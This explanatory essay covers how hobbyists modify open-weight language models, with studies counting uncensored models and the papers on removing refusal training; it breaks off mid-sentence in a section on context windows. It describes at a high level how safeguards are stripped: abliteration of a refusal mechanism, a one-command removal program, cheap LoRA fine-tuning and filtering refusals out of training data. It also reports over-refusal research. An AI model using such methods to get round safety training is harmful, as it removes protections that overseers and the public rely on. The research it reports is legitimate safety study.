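# How hobbyists who modify language models evaluate them, and what AI labs learn from it

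## Open models and the people who modify them

An open-weight language model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can be downloaded and changed by anyone. Since early 2023, thousands of people outside the companies that build these models have been modifying them, usually as a hobby, and publishing the results. Some train a model on extra examples to give it a new style or skill. Others merge several models into one, shrink a model so it can run on a home computer, or edit it so it stops refusing requests.

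Hobbyists who modify a language model have to persuade strangers that the new version is worth downloading. They have developed their own ways to test whether it is, from private lists of questions to public leaderboards. University researchers and AI labs test some of the same properties by other methods. The hobbyists seem to have found the answer first in some cases, but their tests misled them in others.

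### Weights, and what it means to release them

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It converts the text so far into numbers, combines them with billions of stored numbers called weights, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the predictions are good. The trained weights hold everything the model has learned, including how to behave, and the model contains no separate set of rules.

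Companies differ in how much of this they release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels of access. At the most closed levels, the public cannot use the model at all, or can use it only through an app or a programming interface, sometimes with permission to train it further on the company's machines. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the file itself. A fully open release also includes the training data and code, with no restrictions on use, and comes closest to what programmers mean by open source.

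Most downloads now go to models whose training data is not available. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined the download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Models with available training data made up 79% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 39% in 2025. When the data is secret, nobody outside the lab can check whether it included the questions from a popular test. This problem, known as contamination, inflates the model's score.

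Releasing an open model is also permanent. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once, but with an open model it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Hugging Face can take a model's page down, which deters casual users, but copies remain on other sites and private disks.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained on a vast quantity of text. At that point it continues whatever text it gets and has no settled habit of refusing. The labs then train it again to turn it into an assistant, and part of that training teaches it to refuse some requests.

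One common way to teach a model to refuse harmful requests is imitation, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the standard version. Trainers collect ordinary requests with good answers, add harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the weights to make all these replies more probable. The loss for each reply is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, and training lowers the average loss across replies. The formula is the same for refusals and ordinary answers. In earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, a mixture with about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful prompts.

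Labs also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of replies steer the training. They do this because a model trained only to be helpful can become more willing to help with harm, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) explains. But models trained to refuse harmful requests tend to refuse some harmless ones too, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, a model that has learned to decline questions about killing people may also decline a question about killing a frozen computer program. *Refuse without Refusal* separates a refusal into its opening statement and the explanation that follows, and traces much of the over-refusal to the opening statement. Models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests, usually without becoming less safe.

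Anyone who has a model's weights can change its refusals, because they depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, and further training changes those weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews a series of experiments and concludes that refusals added by fine-tuning are shallow. Training on a few hostile examples weakens them, and training on harmless ones can too. One team weakened a closed model's refusals through the company's own fine-tuning service, so the problem isn't limited to open models. But the weakness is much cheaper to exploit when the weights are open, and nobody can recall the modified model.

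Better training may help, though no one has a full answer yet. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal on three models of eight or nine billion weights. The goals were refusals that did not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small, targeted edits could correct. No method achieved all three. The goals may partly conflict, since an edit that lets a lab correct its model's refusals is much like one that lets a modifier remove them.

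### Four kinds of modification

Fine-tuning means training a finished model on extra examples. Modifiers may use it to teach a model a prose style, a minority language, or a specialist vocabulary, or to make it "uncensored", their term for a model whose trained refusals have been removed or reduced by any method. The new training can overwrite old abilities as well as old habits. It can also cause contamination, if the extra examples include test questions, and weaken refusals that the modifier meant to keep. A careful fine-tuner therefore has to check whether the model has learned the new skill and kept its old ones.

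Merging needs no further training. The modifier combines the weights or layers of existing models, hoping to get, for example, the prose of one and the reasoning of another. Which blends will work is hard to predict, so people make many and keep those that test well. Merging therefore depends unusually heavily on the test. If someone picks the best of a hundred merges by one benchmark, part of its lead will come from luck, or from contamination inherited from a parent model. Merges are a small part of what people download. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues examined most closely, which includes image models, their share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025.

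Abliteration edits the weights directly, without retraining, so that the model largely stops refusing. It grew out of research by Arditi and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses. Abliteration suppresses that part. The edit can do too little, leaving a model that still declines or answers with evasive padding, or it can do too much and damage abilities unrelated to refusal. Modifiers therefore tend to report a count of remaining refusals, often with the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original's.

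Quantising stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which requires an expensive graphics card, but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which a decent laptop can run. The rounding loses information, and often nobody had checked how much users would notice. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, found modifiers publishing quantised models without any standard evaluation, so users could not tell how a 4-bit copy compared with the original. In one case, forum members responded by pooling their own tests of 8-, 6-, 5- and 4-bit versions.

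Quantising goes together with repackaging, which converts a model into file formats that home software can read. The person who modified the model usually isn't the one who repackages it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of this supply chain by 10a Labs, found that only 24% of the people who make uncensored models also repackage them. Someone who downloads a compressed copy may therefore be relying on test results for a larger file that they have never run.

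### Where the work happens, and who does it

Most of the models end up on Hugging Face. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced that the chip maker had agreed to buy the site for about $12.9 billion, and said it had more than 18 million users and 3 million models (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Each model has a page, called a model card, where its publisher describes it and reports whatever test results they choose. By Longpre and colleagues' count, the share of downloads going to models published by companies fell from 69% up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share going to models published by individual users rose from 17% to 39%.

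The software for running and altering models is mostly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Conversation happens on Discord, a chat service, and on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum named after the LLaMA models that Meta first released in early 2023. The forum has some standing among professionals. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he trusted pretty much only two evaluations of language models, and one of them was LocalLLaMA's comments section. (The other was Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two models.)

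Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and more than 730,000 comments from the forum, covering March 2023 to January 2025, and read a sample of 134 posts closely. Participants included casual users, enthusiasts and people who work in the industry. A small core wrote much of the discussion, while the median participant in the sampled threads left a single comment. When somebody posted impressive benchmark scores, experienced members accused them of picking favourable tests, or reported that the model had failed on their own tasks. The original poster usually responded by running new tests or releasing an improved version, which made the exchange a haphazard kind of peer review. A single researcher coded the posts. The sample favours the threads with the most comments, so the study describes what the forum argues about better than what its quieter readers do.

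Privacy was one of the reasons members gave for running their own models. One used a model in therapy work and could not send patients' words to a company's servers. Members also wanted reliability, because companies change their hosted models without notice and break what people have built on them. Experimenting at home is also cheap for people who already own the hardware. One member put the electricity cost of processing eight billion tokens at $20, compared with $400 for the cheapest commercial service.

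Members complained of "paternalistic" filters and compared a model limited for safety to a knife too dull to cut. They also used uncensored fine-tunes for fiction, including horror stories and erotic role-play, and defended the role-play as a safer alternative to ordinary pornography.

Reputation is harder to measure, but forum members reward useful work with thanks, attention and sometimes computing power. When one member published a fine-tune called WizardVicunaLM and lacked the means to train larger versions, others lent their machines and produced a family of larger models. Some modifiers also earn money. LocalLLaMA members sell customised models to businesses, and 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known modifier.

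Security work and misuse are difficult to tell apart from outside. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software 16% each. It classed 411 applications, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning built for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards, and the rest as ambiguous. A language model did the sorting and no human checked its accuracy, so these figures are rough. The count also leaves out everyone who runs a model privately and publishes nothing. Still, 411 is too many to blame on sorting errors alone, so a complete account of the hobby has to include misuse.

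### "Censorship" or "safety training"

Hobbyists who modify models call trained refusals censorship, while the labs call the work that produces them safety training or safety post-training. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely used program for removing refusals, told the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that removal "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. On this view, a model is a tool, and its owner should decide what to ask it. Many LocalLLaMA members add that bad actors will exist with or without open models, and that refusals therefore burden honest users and stop few criminals.

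The labs' reason is that a capable model will help anyone who asks unless somebody trains it not to. The worry is greater when the weights are open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open models as a shared international concern, because the risks cross borders, release is irreversible and the safeguards are "relatively easy to remove". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, conceded to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but said this was very different from offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

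The modifiers' case rests partly on over-refusal. Models do decline harmless requests, and a novelist who runs into that has a real grievance. But the usual remedy also removes refusals of harmful requests, and the two sides disagree about whether the freedom gained on harmless requests is worth the help given on harmful ones. Hugging Face bases its restrictions on a model's purpose. Its policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in October 2026 it removed one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, yet Stokel-Walker found others with similar advertising still up. Arditi, whose research abliteration builds on, told him, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Neither side's word for the behavior is neutral. "Refusal" is closer to neutral because it describes what the model does without judging whether it should.

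### What counted as evidence, and who knew first

Hobbyists who modify open models have done extensive testing. For each test, we can ask what counted as evidence that a model was good and who knew the result first.

People wanted different things from a modified model. A novelist wanted lively prose, a security tester wanted direct answers, and someone competing on a leaderboard wanted a high score. They therefore accepted different evidence that a model was good, including benchmark scores, refusal rates, download counts and other users' opinions. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on the rest.

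It is harder to establish who discovered something first. Much of the modifiers' discussion took place on Discord, which search engines do not index, and a lab may know something for months before publishing it. Outsiders cannot compare private knowledge, so a discovery has to be dated by a public, checkable statement, such as a forum post, a model card, a paper or a recorded code change. An uploaded model described on its card as no longer refusing requests would count, because anyone could download and test it, but a hobbyist's or lab's later recollection of having known all along would not.

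## Four attempts to count and test uncensored models

Uncensored models are hard to count because anyone can upload one to Hugging Face under any name, with or without a description. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 11,598 models in August 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reported 8,608 two months later, and 10a Labs reported 12,360 in September 2026. A public catalogue, updated hourly, lists more than 15,000 models from over 3,600 authors.

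These numbers look like a growth curve with one odd dip, but they count different things.

| Count | Total | Period | What qualifies | How they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | To July 2025 | Any model without proper safeguards, modified or not | Searches, then a classifier trained on labelled examples |
| Sokhansanj | 8,608 | To September 2025 | A telling word in the name, tags or model card | Keyword search |
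| 10a Labs | 12,360 | January 2024 to March 2026 | Safety training deliberately removed | Keyword search, then sorting by GPT-5 |
| Public catalogue | Over 15,000 | Continuous | Refusals removed, including repackaged versions | Running list |

### Why the totals differ

Most of the entries are copies. Compressed copies of existing models make up 75% of the total from Lin and colleagues and 66% of the total from 10a Labs. In Sokhansanj's data, 54% of the repositories (the folders that hold published models) contain files in GGUF, a common format for running models at home, and most of those are probably copies too. Without the copies, the three totals are roughly 3,000, 4,000 and 4,000 models. They are close partly by luck, because the studies cover different periods and use different definitions. 10a Labs started its count in January 2024, which leaves out the hobby's first year, and its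 total includes 178 datasets.

Lin and colleagues used the broadest definition, counting any model that lacks safeguards, even if nobody had removed any. Their list includes GPT-J and GPT-Neo, early models from the research group EleutherAI that were never trained to refuse requests, and several unmodified models from the French company Mistral. Seven of these original releases account for about 40% of the downloads counted, so the paper's average of 15,461 downloads per model is a poor measure of how often people downloaded hobbyists' models.

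Lin and colleagues' date for the first uncensored models, 2 March 2022, is misleading. Hugging Face assigned that date to every model already on the site when it began recording dates, as *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) explains.

Keyword searches return models that aren't uncensored and miss some that are. Sokhansanj looked for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered", but also for "roleplay", which describes many models whose refusals nobody has changed. He also searched for "freed", which is probably why an account called FreedomIntelligence appears among his largest hosts. When 10a Labs ran its own searches, 30% of the results were irrelevant. Keyword searches also miss any uncensored model with an unremarkable name and a blank card.

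10a Labs asked GPT-5 to weed those out, but nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand. The best available clue to its error rate comes from Lin and colleagues, who tried simpler methods before settling on their own. On a test set split evenly between censored and uncensored models, keyword matching got 74% right, and Llama 3.3, an older language model, got 85% right from the models' descriptions. GPT-5 is more capable and probably did better, but if it got even a few per cent wrong, it mislabelled hundreds of the 17,727 candidates.

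Lin and colleagues' own method starts with a graph linking each model to the models and datasets its publisher built it from. They then trained a classifier on 1,218 uncensored and 1,218 censored models. It uses a model's description and information about its relatives in the graph, so it can flag a model whose card never calls it uncensored, as long as the card names an uncensored parent and a toxic dataset. The classifier labelled almost 99% of the known models correctly, but the "correct" labels came from publishers' descriptions, which it also uses. The score therefore measures how closely the classifier's labels match those descriptions, and somebody still had to run the models to find out how they behave.

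### What happened when researchers ran the models

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, which the language model DeepSeek R1 drafted and he edited. He avoided well-known test sets in case the people who modified the models had trained them on those sets. GPT-5 judged how far each reply complied. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

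The judge seems to have been reliable. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies for compliance himself, and GPT-5's labels matched his on 99.7% of them. He was the only person labelling, so this shows that GPT-5's labels fit his idea of compliance, which others might dispute in borderline cases. A weaker judge gave slightly different results for the same 25 models. In a preprint Sokhansanj (2025) posted a month earlier, a DeepSeek model whose labels matched his only 89% of the time put average compliance at 74.1% for modified models and 18.8% for unmodified ones. The gap between the two groups is far too large for either judge's errors to explain.

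The 19.2% and 80.0% figures describe different groups of models, not the same models before and after modification. But at least three of the five unmodified models have direct descendants among the 20. Modification had a large but very uneven effect. According to the preprint, compliance rose from 4% to 67% in one of these pairs, from 12% to 82% in another and from 41% to 59% in the third.

The 80% figure is also a poor estimate for uncensored models in general. Sokhansanj favoured large, recent models when he chose the 20. The smallest has about 14 billion weights, while the most common size in his dataset is about eight billion.

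Some of the requests were objectionable only under Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Unmodified models already answered many of these, which raised their average compliance rate. They almost never complied with requests for plainly harmful instructions, while the modified models did so more than 75% of the time.

Lin and colleagues compared uncensored models with the models they were made from. They picked 48 uncensored models at random, 12 for each of four methods of making them, and added their parent models. That gave them 84 models they considered uncensored and 22 censored ones. They sent each model 55 harmful requests and counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases.

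| Method | Parent models answered | Resulting models answered |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

Fine-tuning and abliteration removed most refusals, while merging and compression mostly preserved the parent models' behavior. With 12 models per method, the difference between 78% and 68% may be due to chance. The paper reported that all 84 models were uncensored, yet on average they answered only 69% of the requests.

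Lin and colleagues took the 227 phrases from scripts that modifiers had written to delete refusals from their training data. This could bias the result, because a model trained on such data has never seen those phrases in its new examples. It may have learned to decline in other words, which the test would count as an answer. But two language models also rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. Both gave the uncensored models more than 4 on average and the censored ones less than 2, so the main finding doesn't depend on the phrases.

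### A few accounts make most of the copies

Many people make uncensored models, but a few accounts do much of the repackaging. 10a Labs found that 61% of the people who made uncensored models had published just one, while three accounts produced 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. The largest account takes requests from the public and has a page with about 3,000 discussions. Another converts models of every kind and has published more than 26,000, but only 364 of them appear in the count.

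10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original, but other people made about 1,800 copies of one modifier's 192 models, or more than nine per model.

Downloads are just as concentrated. Among the 1,303 accounts in Sokhansanj's data, the top five received 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 received 85.8%. In his abstract, he mistakenly calls the top five accounts "the top 5%", which would be 65 accounts. 10a Labs then repeated the mistake and also described the figure as a share of models instead of downloads.

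10a Labs argues that deleting an original model achieves little once other accounts hold copies, and that changes at the few large repackagers would matter more. Lin and colleagues provide good evidence for the first claim. They searched five other model-sharing sites and found a third of their models on at least one. The second claim is plausible but harder to test. One of the three largest repackagers has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, but 10a Labs does not report how many of those models became harder to find.

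Compressed (quantised) copies probably receive far more than the 10.1% of downloads that Sokhansanj reports. He concludes that hobbyists prefer full-size files, but he counted every model without a clear label as full-size. The account with the most downloads in his data, 21.5% of the total, is the one that 10a Labs identifies as the largest maker of compressed copies, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% figure.

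### Output after removal became automatic

Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of a model's internals. Then Weidmann released the program mentioned earlier, which removes them with a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November. People published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Over those four and a half months, the number of people who had ever made one grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

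The program accounts for most, but perhaps not all, of this rise. It produced 54% of the new originals in early 2026, which leaves about 155 a month from other methods, still well above 89. However, a fifth of all originals have no stated method, and the program may have produced some of those too.

New GitHub applications that use uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began months before the program came out, and the increase in models did not immediately lead to more use. 10a Labs attributes the growth to Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command. The evidence for this is mainly the timing, though 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their documentation, compared with 14% that mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

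The share of these applications counted as malicious depends on who classifies them. 10a Labs classed 25% as malicious, using a scheme with no category for harmless applications. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues spent seven days reviewing GitHub projects by hand. They found 229 applications built on uncensored models and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious and most of the others benign.

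"Malicious" also means different things in the two studies. Lin and colleagues filed all 14 of theirs under adult role-play or storytelling, which many users would not call malicious, although one of the 14 imitates Hitler and produces hate speech. 10a Labs included hacking and fraud tools, but found only nine dedicated malware generators. The malicious share also depends on where researchers look. Among 52 commercial websites that ran on uncensored models, Lin and colleagues put 43 in their malicious categories, mostly for erotic role-play. Neither 6% nor 25% is a good estimate of how often people use uncensored models to do harm.

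### What modifiers already knew

Research lagged behind the growth in uncensored models. Lin and colleagues counted 42 new ones a month in April 2023 and 872 a month by March 2025. Their paper appeared in August 2025, and 10a Labs followed more than a year later.

By then, modifiers already knew that uncensored models answer more requests, because they had made them for that purpose. They said so in the models' names and tags, which the researchers used to find them. The researchers also borrowed the modifiers' list of phrases that indicate a refusal.

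The researchers contributed mainly by studying uncensored models as a group. A modifier can see a model's download count and perhaps a few copies, but it takes a systematic search to show that three accounts make half of all the copies, that a third of the models have spread to other sites, or that people have built hundreds of applications on them. Lin and colleagues also compared parent models with their offspring, which measured what modifiers mostly knew from trying models one at a time.

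Modifiers can learn very little from these studies about whether a modified model is any good. Sokhansanj writes that modified models perform about as well as before on harmless tasks, but he didn't test them on any. His own evidence is that only about 3% of their replies to unsafe requests were errors or gibberish, and a model could meet that standard and still be poor at fiction or programming. Lin and colleagues also tested only harmful requests, so neither study can show whether the modifications fixed the over-refusal that modifiers complain about.

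## The uncensored fine-tunes of 2023 and the papers that followed

Hobbyists who began publishing uncensored chat models in spring 2023 had much less evidence about them than researchers gathered later. They mostly tried a few prompts and reported what happened. Benchmark scores came afterwards, and it was already clear from an argument over a cruder model that such scores could be badly misleading.

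### A truthfulness score for GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than three million threads from 4chan's "politically incorrect" message board, where many users post racist and antisemitic abuse. He then let bots running the model post on the same board without telling its users, and the bots wrote over 30,000 messages in a few days. Kilcher called it "the most horrible model on the internet". People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face cut off access, according to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI.

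Kilcher defended the model partly by citing its score on TruthfulQA. When a safety researcher complained that he had designed the model to produce harmful content, he replied that it was more truthful than GPT-3 on standard benchmarks, and Fortune (2022) reported his view that it did "significantly better". TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. Language models pick up these misconceptions from human writing, and at the time larger models tended to do worse on the benchmark than smaller ones.

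GPT-4chan beat GPT-3 and GPT-J on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but The Gradient pointed out that all three did worse than random guessing. One of the benchmark's creators put GPT-4chan's score at 22.5% and guessing at 22.6%. Training on 4chan posts had probably made the model forget some misconceptions and answer more randomly. If so, training GPT-J on random strings of text would have raised its score even more. GPT-4chan also scored higher when it wrote its own answers, but TruthfulQA accepts any reply that avoids a false statement, including an irrelevant one.

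The score still influenced Hugging Face's decision to keep hosting the model. In *Decision to Post*, a thread on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer asked why Kilcher had let it post so much unfiltered text. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, answered that the experiment was "pretty bad and inappropriate" but that the company had decided to keep hosting the model. One reason he gave was that it had exposed limitations in existing benchmarks by outperforming GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. Hugging Face restricted access soon afterwards and then disabled it.

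Kilcher later argued that his point had been to expose the benchmark's flaws. The Gradient knew of no earlier statement in which he said this, though Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, describes his video as a critique of TruthfulQA. Whatever he intended, the score could not settle the complaint, because a model can avoid popular misconceptions and still write abuse.

His critics had no good measure of offensiveness either. One participant in the thread tried the model four times and got three offensive replies. Kilcher challenged another to name a concrete harm the model could cause that other free models or a list of swear words could not cause equally well. Liang and Reich (2022), two Stanford professors, collected 360 signatures for an open letter that focused instead on his conduct. They accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, but not to post its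 output to unsuspecting people.

### Leaving the refusals out

In 2023, people turned LLaMA into chatbots by training it on conversations with ChatGPT. Those conversations included ChatGPT's refusals, so the chatbots, such as Vicuna and WizardLM, learned to refuse in much the same words. A group of volunteers responded by deleting refusals and moralising from Vicuna's training data. They trained LLaMA on the rest and published the uncensored model by about 30 April.

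Eric Hartford, who later made the well-known Dolphin series of models, adapted the volunteers' filter for WizardLM. His version with seven billion weights was on Hugging Face by 11 May, and larger ones appeared around the same time. He had gone back to LLaMA and trained it on conversations that now contained few refusals, rather than removing refusals from a finished model.

Hartford gave his reasons in *Uncensored Models*, a blog post from May 2023. He wrote that ChatGPT has the values of American popular culture, with a progressive slant, and that other countries and factions deserve their own models. He also argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, including novels with murderous characters, erotic role-play and curiosity. He thought that a computer's owner should decide what it does: "My toaster toasts when I want." He also wanted people to be able to add whatever values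 they choose to a model, which he called composable alignment, and for that they need a chatbot without any values built in.

Hartford printed an exchange from WizardLM's training data to show what he was deleting. The user wanted to hide a short message in a list of quotations about success, as a spy might, and the chatbot declined to assist with espionage. Hartford told readers who opposed uncensored models altogether that they were probably on the wrong blog, but he did not object to all refusals. He called them "unarguably a good thing" for popular public services, which he thought should not teach people to make bombs.

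### Objections

A reader asked under Hartford's post how to identify biased answers without introducing his own bias. The question mattered because some of the people cleaning training data in spring 2023 removed opinions they disliked as well as refusals, which are fairly easy to recognise. In *V4.3 Early Testing* (2023), a Hugging Face thread about the uncensored Vicuna, one contributor described removing role-play scenarios from another dataset because they featured a time traveller urging humanity to get diversity and equitable housing right. Another wanted to add hardcore erotic stories to make the model less "wholesome". A model trained on such data isn't the neutral base that composable alignment requires.

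Hartford also received a formal complaint about copyright in May. Meta had restricted who could use LLaMA, and in *Legal issue(s)* a user objected that Hartford had published complete weights derived from Meta's property. The usual workaround was to publish a delta, the difference between the new weights and the originals, which is useless without Meta's file. Hartford agreed to publish a delta instead. Other users accused the complainant of bad faith, and Hugging Face's staff closed the thread because of personal attacks. In *update license*, Ezi (2023) corrected a related problem by changing the model's stated licence from Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use, to "other".

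Someone posted an ethics complaint titled *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, apparently as a joke. They threatened to call "the internet police" about "thought crimes", and most people who replied played along.

### The evidence that came with the models

The volunteers tested their uncensored Vicuna by chatting with it. The first tester reported "No refusals" but wrote that creativity was perhaps somewhat low and that some replies stopped too early. The same tester later got refusals, mostly to questions that opened a conversation. Some contained moralising language that the tester could not find in the training data. The group suspected that the cause was a standard introduction, attached to every training conversation, that described the model as an artificial intelligence.

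The tester also searched the training data for leftover stock phrases, found 138 occurrences of seven phrases, including 83 of "As an artificial intelligence", and removed them for the next version. This was a more careful measurement than most hobbyists made at the time, but it covered only the training data, and nobody in the thread counted how often the model refused.

Hartford offered a single test prompt, a request for a string of obscene insults. He printed ChatGPT's refusal and promised that readers would find his model "much more compliant", but he didn't print his model's answer, and one reader complained about the omission. When he announced another uncensored model on LocalLLaMA on 13 May, he asked people to do no harm with it and gave no test results. The post still reached a score of 350, far above most of the posts around it.

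The model cards added little. The card for the smallest version, Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-7B-Uncensored*, was 449 bytes long in May 2023, too short for a table of results. Around early 2024, a bot proposed adding leaderboard scores, which would have made the card almost ten times longer.

QuixiAI's *WizardLM 30B Uncensored*, the card for a larger version, now has scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models. The tests cover school science, general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, and again include TruthfulQA. The card has two tables with identical scores on the tests they share, but the average is 52.3 in the first and 56.5 in the second because the second leaves out a reading test on which the model did badly. The scores are evidence that the model could still answer exam questions, but not that it refused less than the original WizardLM.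 The card doesn't give the original's scores for comparison, so a reader can't tell whether the filtering made the model worse at these tests.

Users' reports were more relevant, but they conflicted. In the thread about the "unethical" model, one user found it "refreshingly honest and direct". Another got a stock refusal, asked what "uncensored" meant, and then found that the model needed "some reassurance" before it would comply. Hartford warned on his cards that an uncensored model "has no guardrails", but reports like the second suggest that some remained. He later wrote on the card for *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b* that LLaMA has ethical beliefs of its own, so there is no such thing as a "truly uncensored" model.

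None of these releases came with a refusal rate, though anyone with both models could have sent the same hundred requests to the original WizardLM and to Hartford's version and counted the refusals. On 13 May a LocalLLaMA member posted a contest between the uncensored WizardLM and a rival chatbot, with GPT-4 as the judge, but this could not isolate the effect of the filtering. Hartford had argued for uncensored models partly on the grounds of bias and fiction, yet the releases included no test of whether the political slant had changed or whether the models wrote better fiction. They also included no test of whether the models' answers to dangerous questions were correct.

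### Three papers in October 2023

Academic measurements followed in October 2023, when three groups published papers on removing refusals by fine-tuning.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang and colleagues tested whether a little harmful training data could undo a model's safety training without otherwise damaging the model. They measured how often eight models from five organisations answered harmful questions and how well the models scored on ordinary benchmarks. After fine-tuning on this data, the models answered most of the harmful questions and largely kept their general abilities.

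Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning the largest Llama 2-Chat model, which has 70 billion weights, to undo its safety training. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, they reported that the resulting model refused about 1% of requests on two sets of harmful requests.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues found that customers who fine-tune a chatbot can remove its safeguards, deliberately or by accident. They had GPT-4 judge replies to 330 harmful requests, and found that this happened with both OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-Chat.

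By then hobbyists had been publicly training chatbots not to refuse for about five months. Anyone who read a model page in May 2023 could have learned that refusals depended on the training data and that an amateur could produce a chatbot with far fewer of them. The researchers tested a harder case because they started from finished models, including Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse and had released that July. Hartford had started from LLaMA, which had no refusal training to undo. It was reasonable to guess from his results that further training would remove Llama 2-Chat's refusals too. The researchers confirmed this for the finished models they tested, and measured how completely the refusals disappeared and how much general ability the models kept. Labs have since used similar fine-tuning to test their own open models before release.

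### When the training data is harmless

Qi and colleagues also reported a new finding, that fine-tuning can weaken a chatbot's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. After they fine-tuned chatbots on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful reply rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2-Chat model and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Deliberately removing the safeguards produces much higher rates, but a business that fine-tuned a chatbot on its own customer-service records would have had no reason to expect any change.

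Forum users do not seem to have reported this effect earlier. In threads from spring 2023, modifiers described the opposite problem, that models still refused requests after they had tried to remove the refusals. Most modifiers were then training base models, which rarely refused requests to begin with. Someone who fine-tuned a finished chatbot to improve its prose was also unlikely to complain if it refused less afterwards. To detect the effect, a modifier would have needed to send the model harmful requests before and after training and count how many it answered, and modifiers were not doing that even for models they called uncensored.

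### How fragile refusal training looks now

Qi and another group of colleagues later explained part of the weakness in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025). They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If a model begins with a refusal, the rest tends to follow, and even a base model becomes much safer when it is forced to start that way. Fine-tuning changes those opening tokens most, which helps to explain why so little of it can undo a model's refusals. Training that protected the opening tokens made the safeguards more durable against some fine-tuning attacks, but neither it nor any of the three methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared in 2026 is a complete remedy.

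Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may work better than teaching it to refuse. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training text, then trained models of about seven billion weights from scratch. They tried to put the knowledge back with up to 300 million tokens of further training, but this worked far less well than it did on models whose safeguards were added at the end of training. Hartford had also filtered training data to change what a model learned, but for the opposite purpose. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies in the prompt.

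## Longer context windows, from a hobbyist's blog to laboratory models

In summer 2023, some hobbyists from the forum that had welcomed Hartford's uncensored models took on a measurable problem, the short context window of the original LLaMA models. The context window is the amount of text a model can read at a time. For these models it was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, which was too short for a long conversation or a story of several chapters. Between June and September, people writing on a blog, on Reddit and at Meta worked out how to extend the window of an already trained model to many times its original length.

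### How a model keeps track of word order

A language model weights earlier tokens by comparing vectors, lists of numbers that it computes for each token. Without some record of word order, "dog bites man" would look much like "man bites dog" in this comparison. LLaMA and many other models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. RoPE splits each vector into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as the hand of a dial, and turns the hand further the later the token appears in the text. The comparison between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

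Each dial turns at its own speed. For a token at position m, dial i turns through an angle of m × θᵢ radians, where

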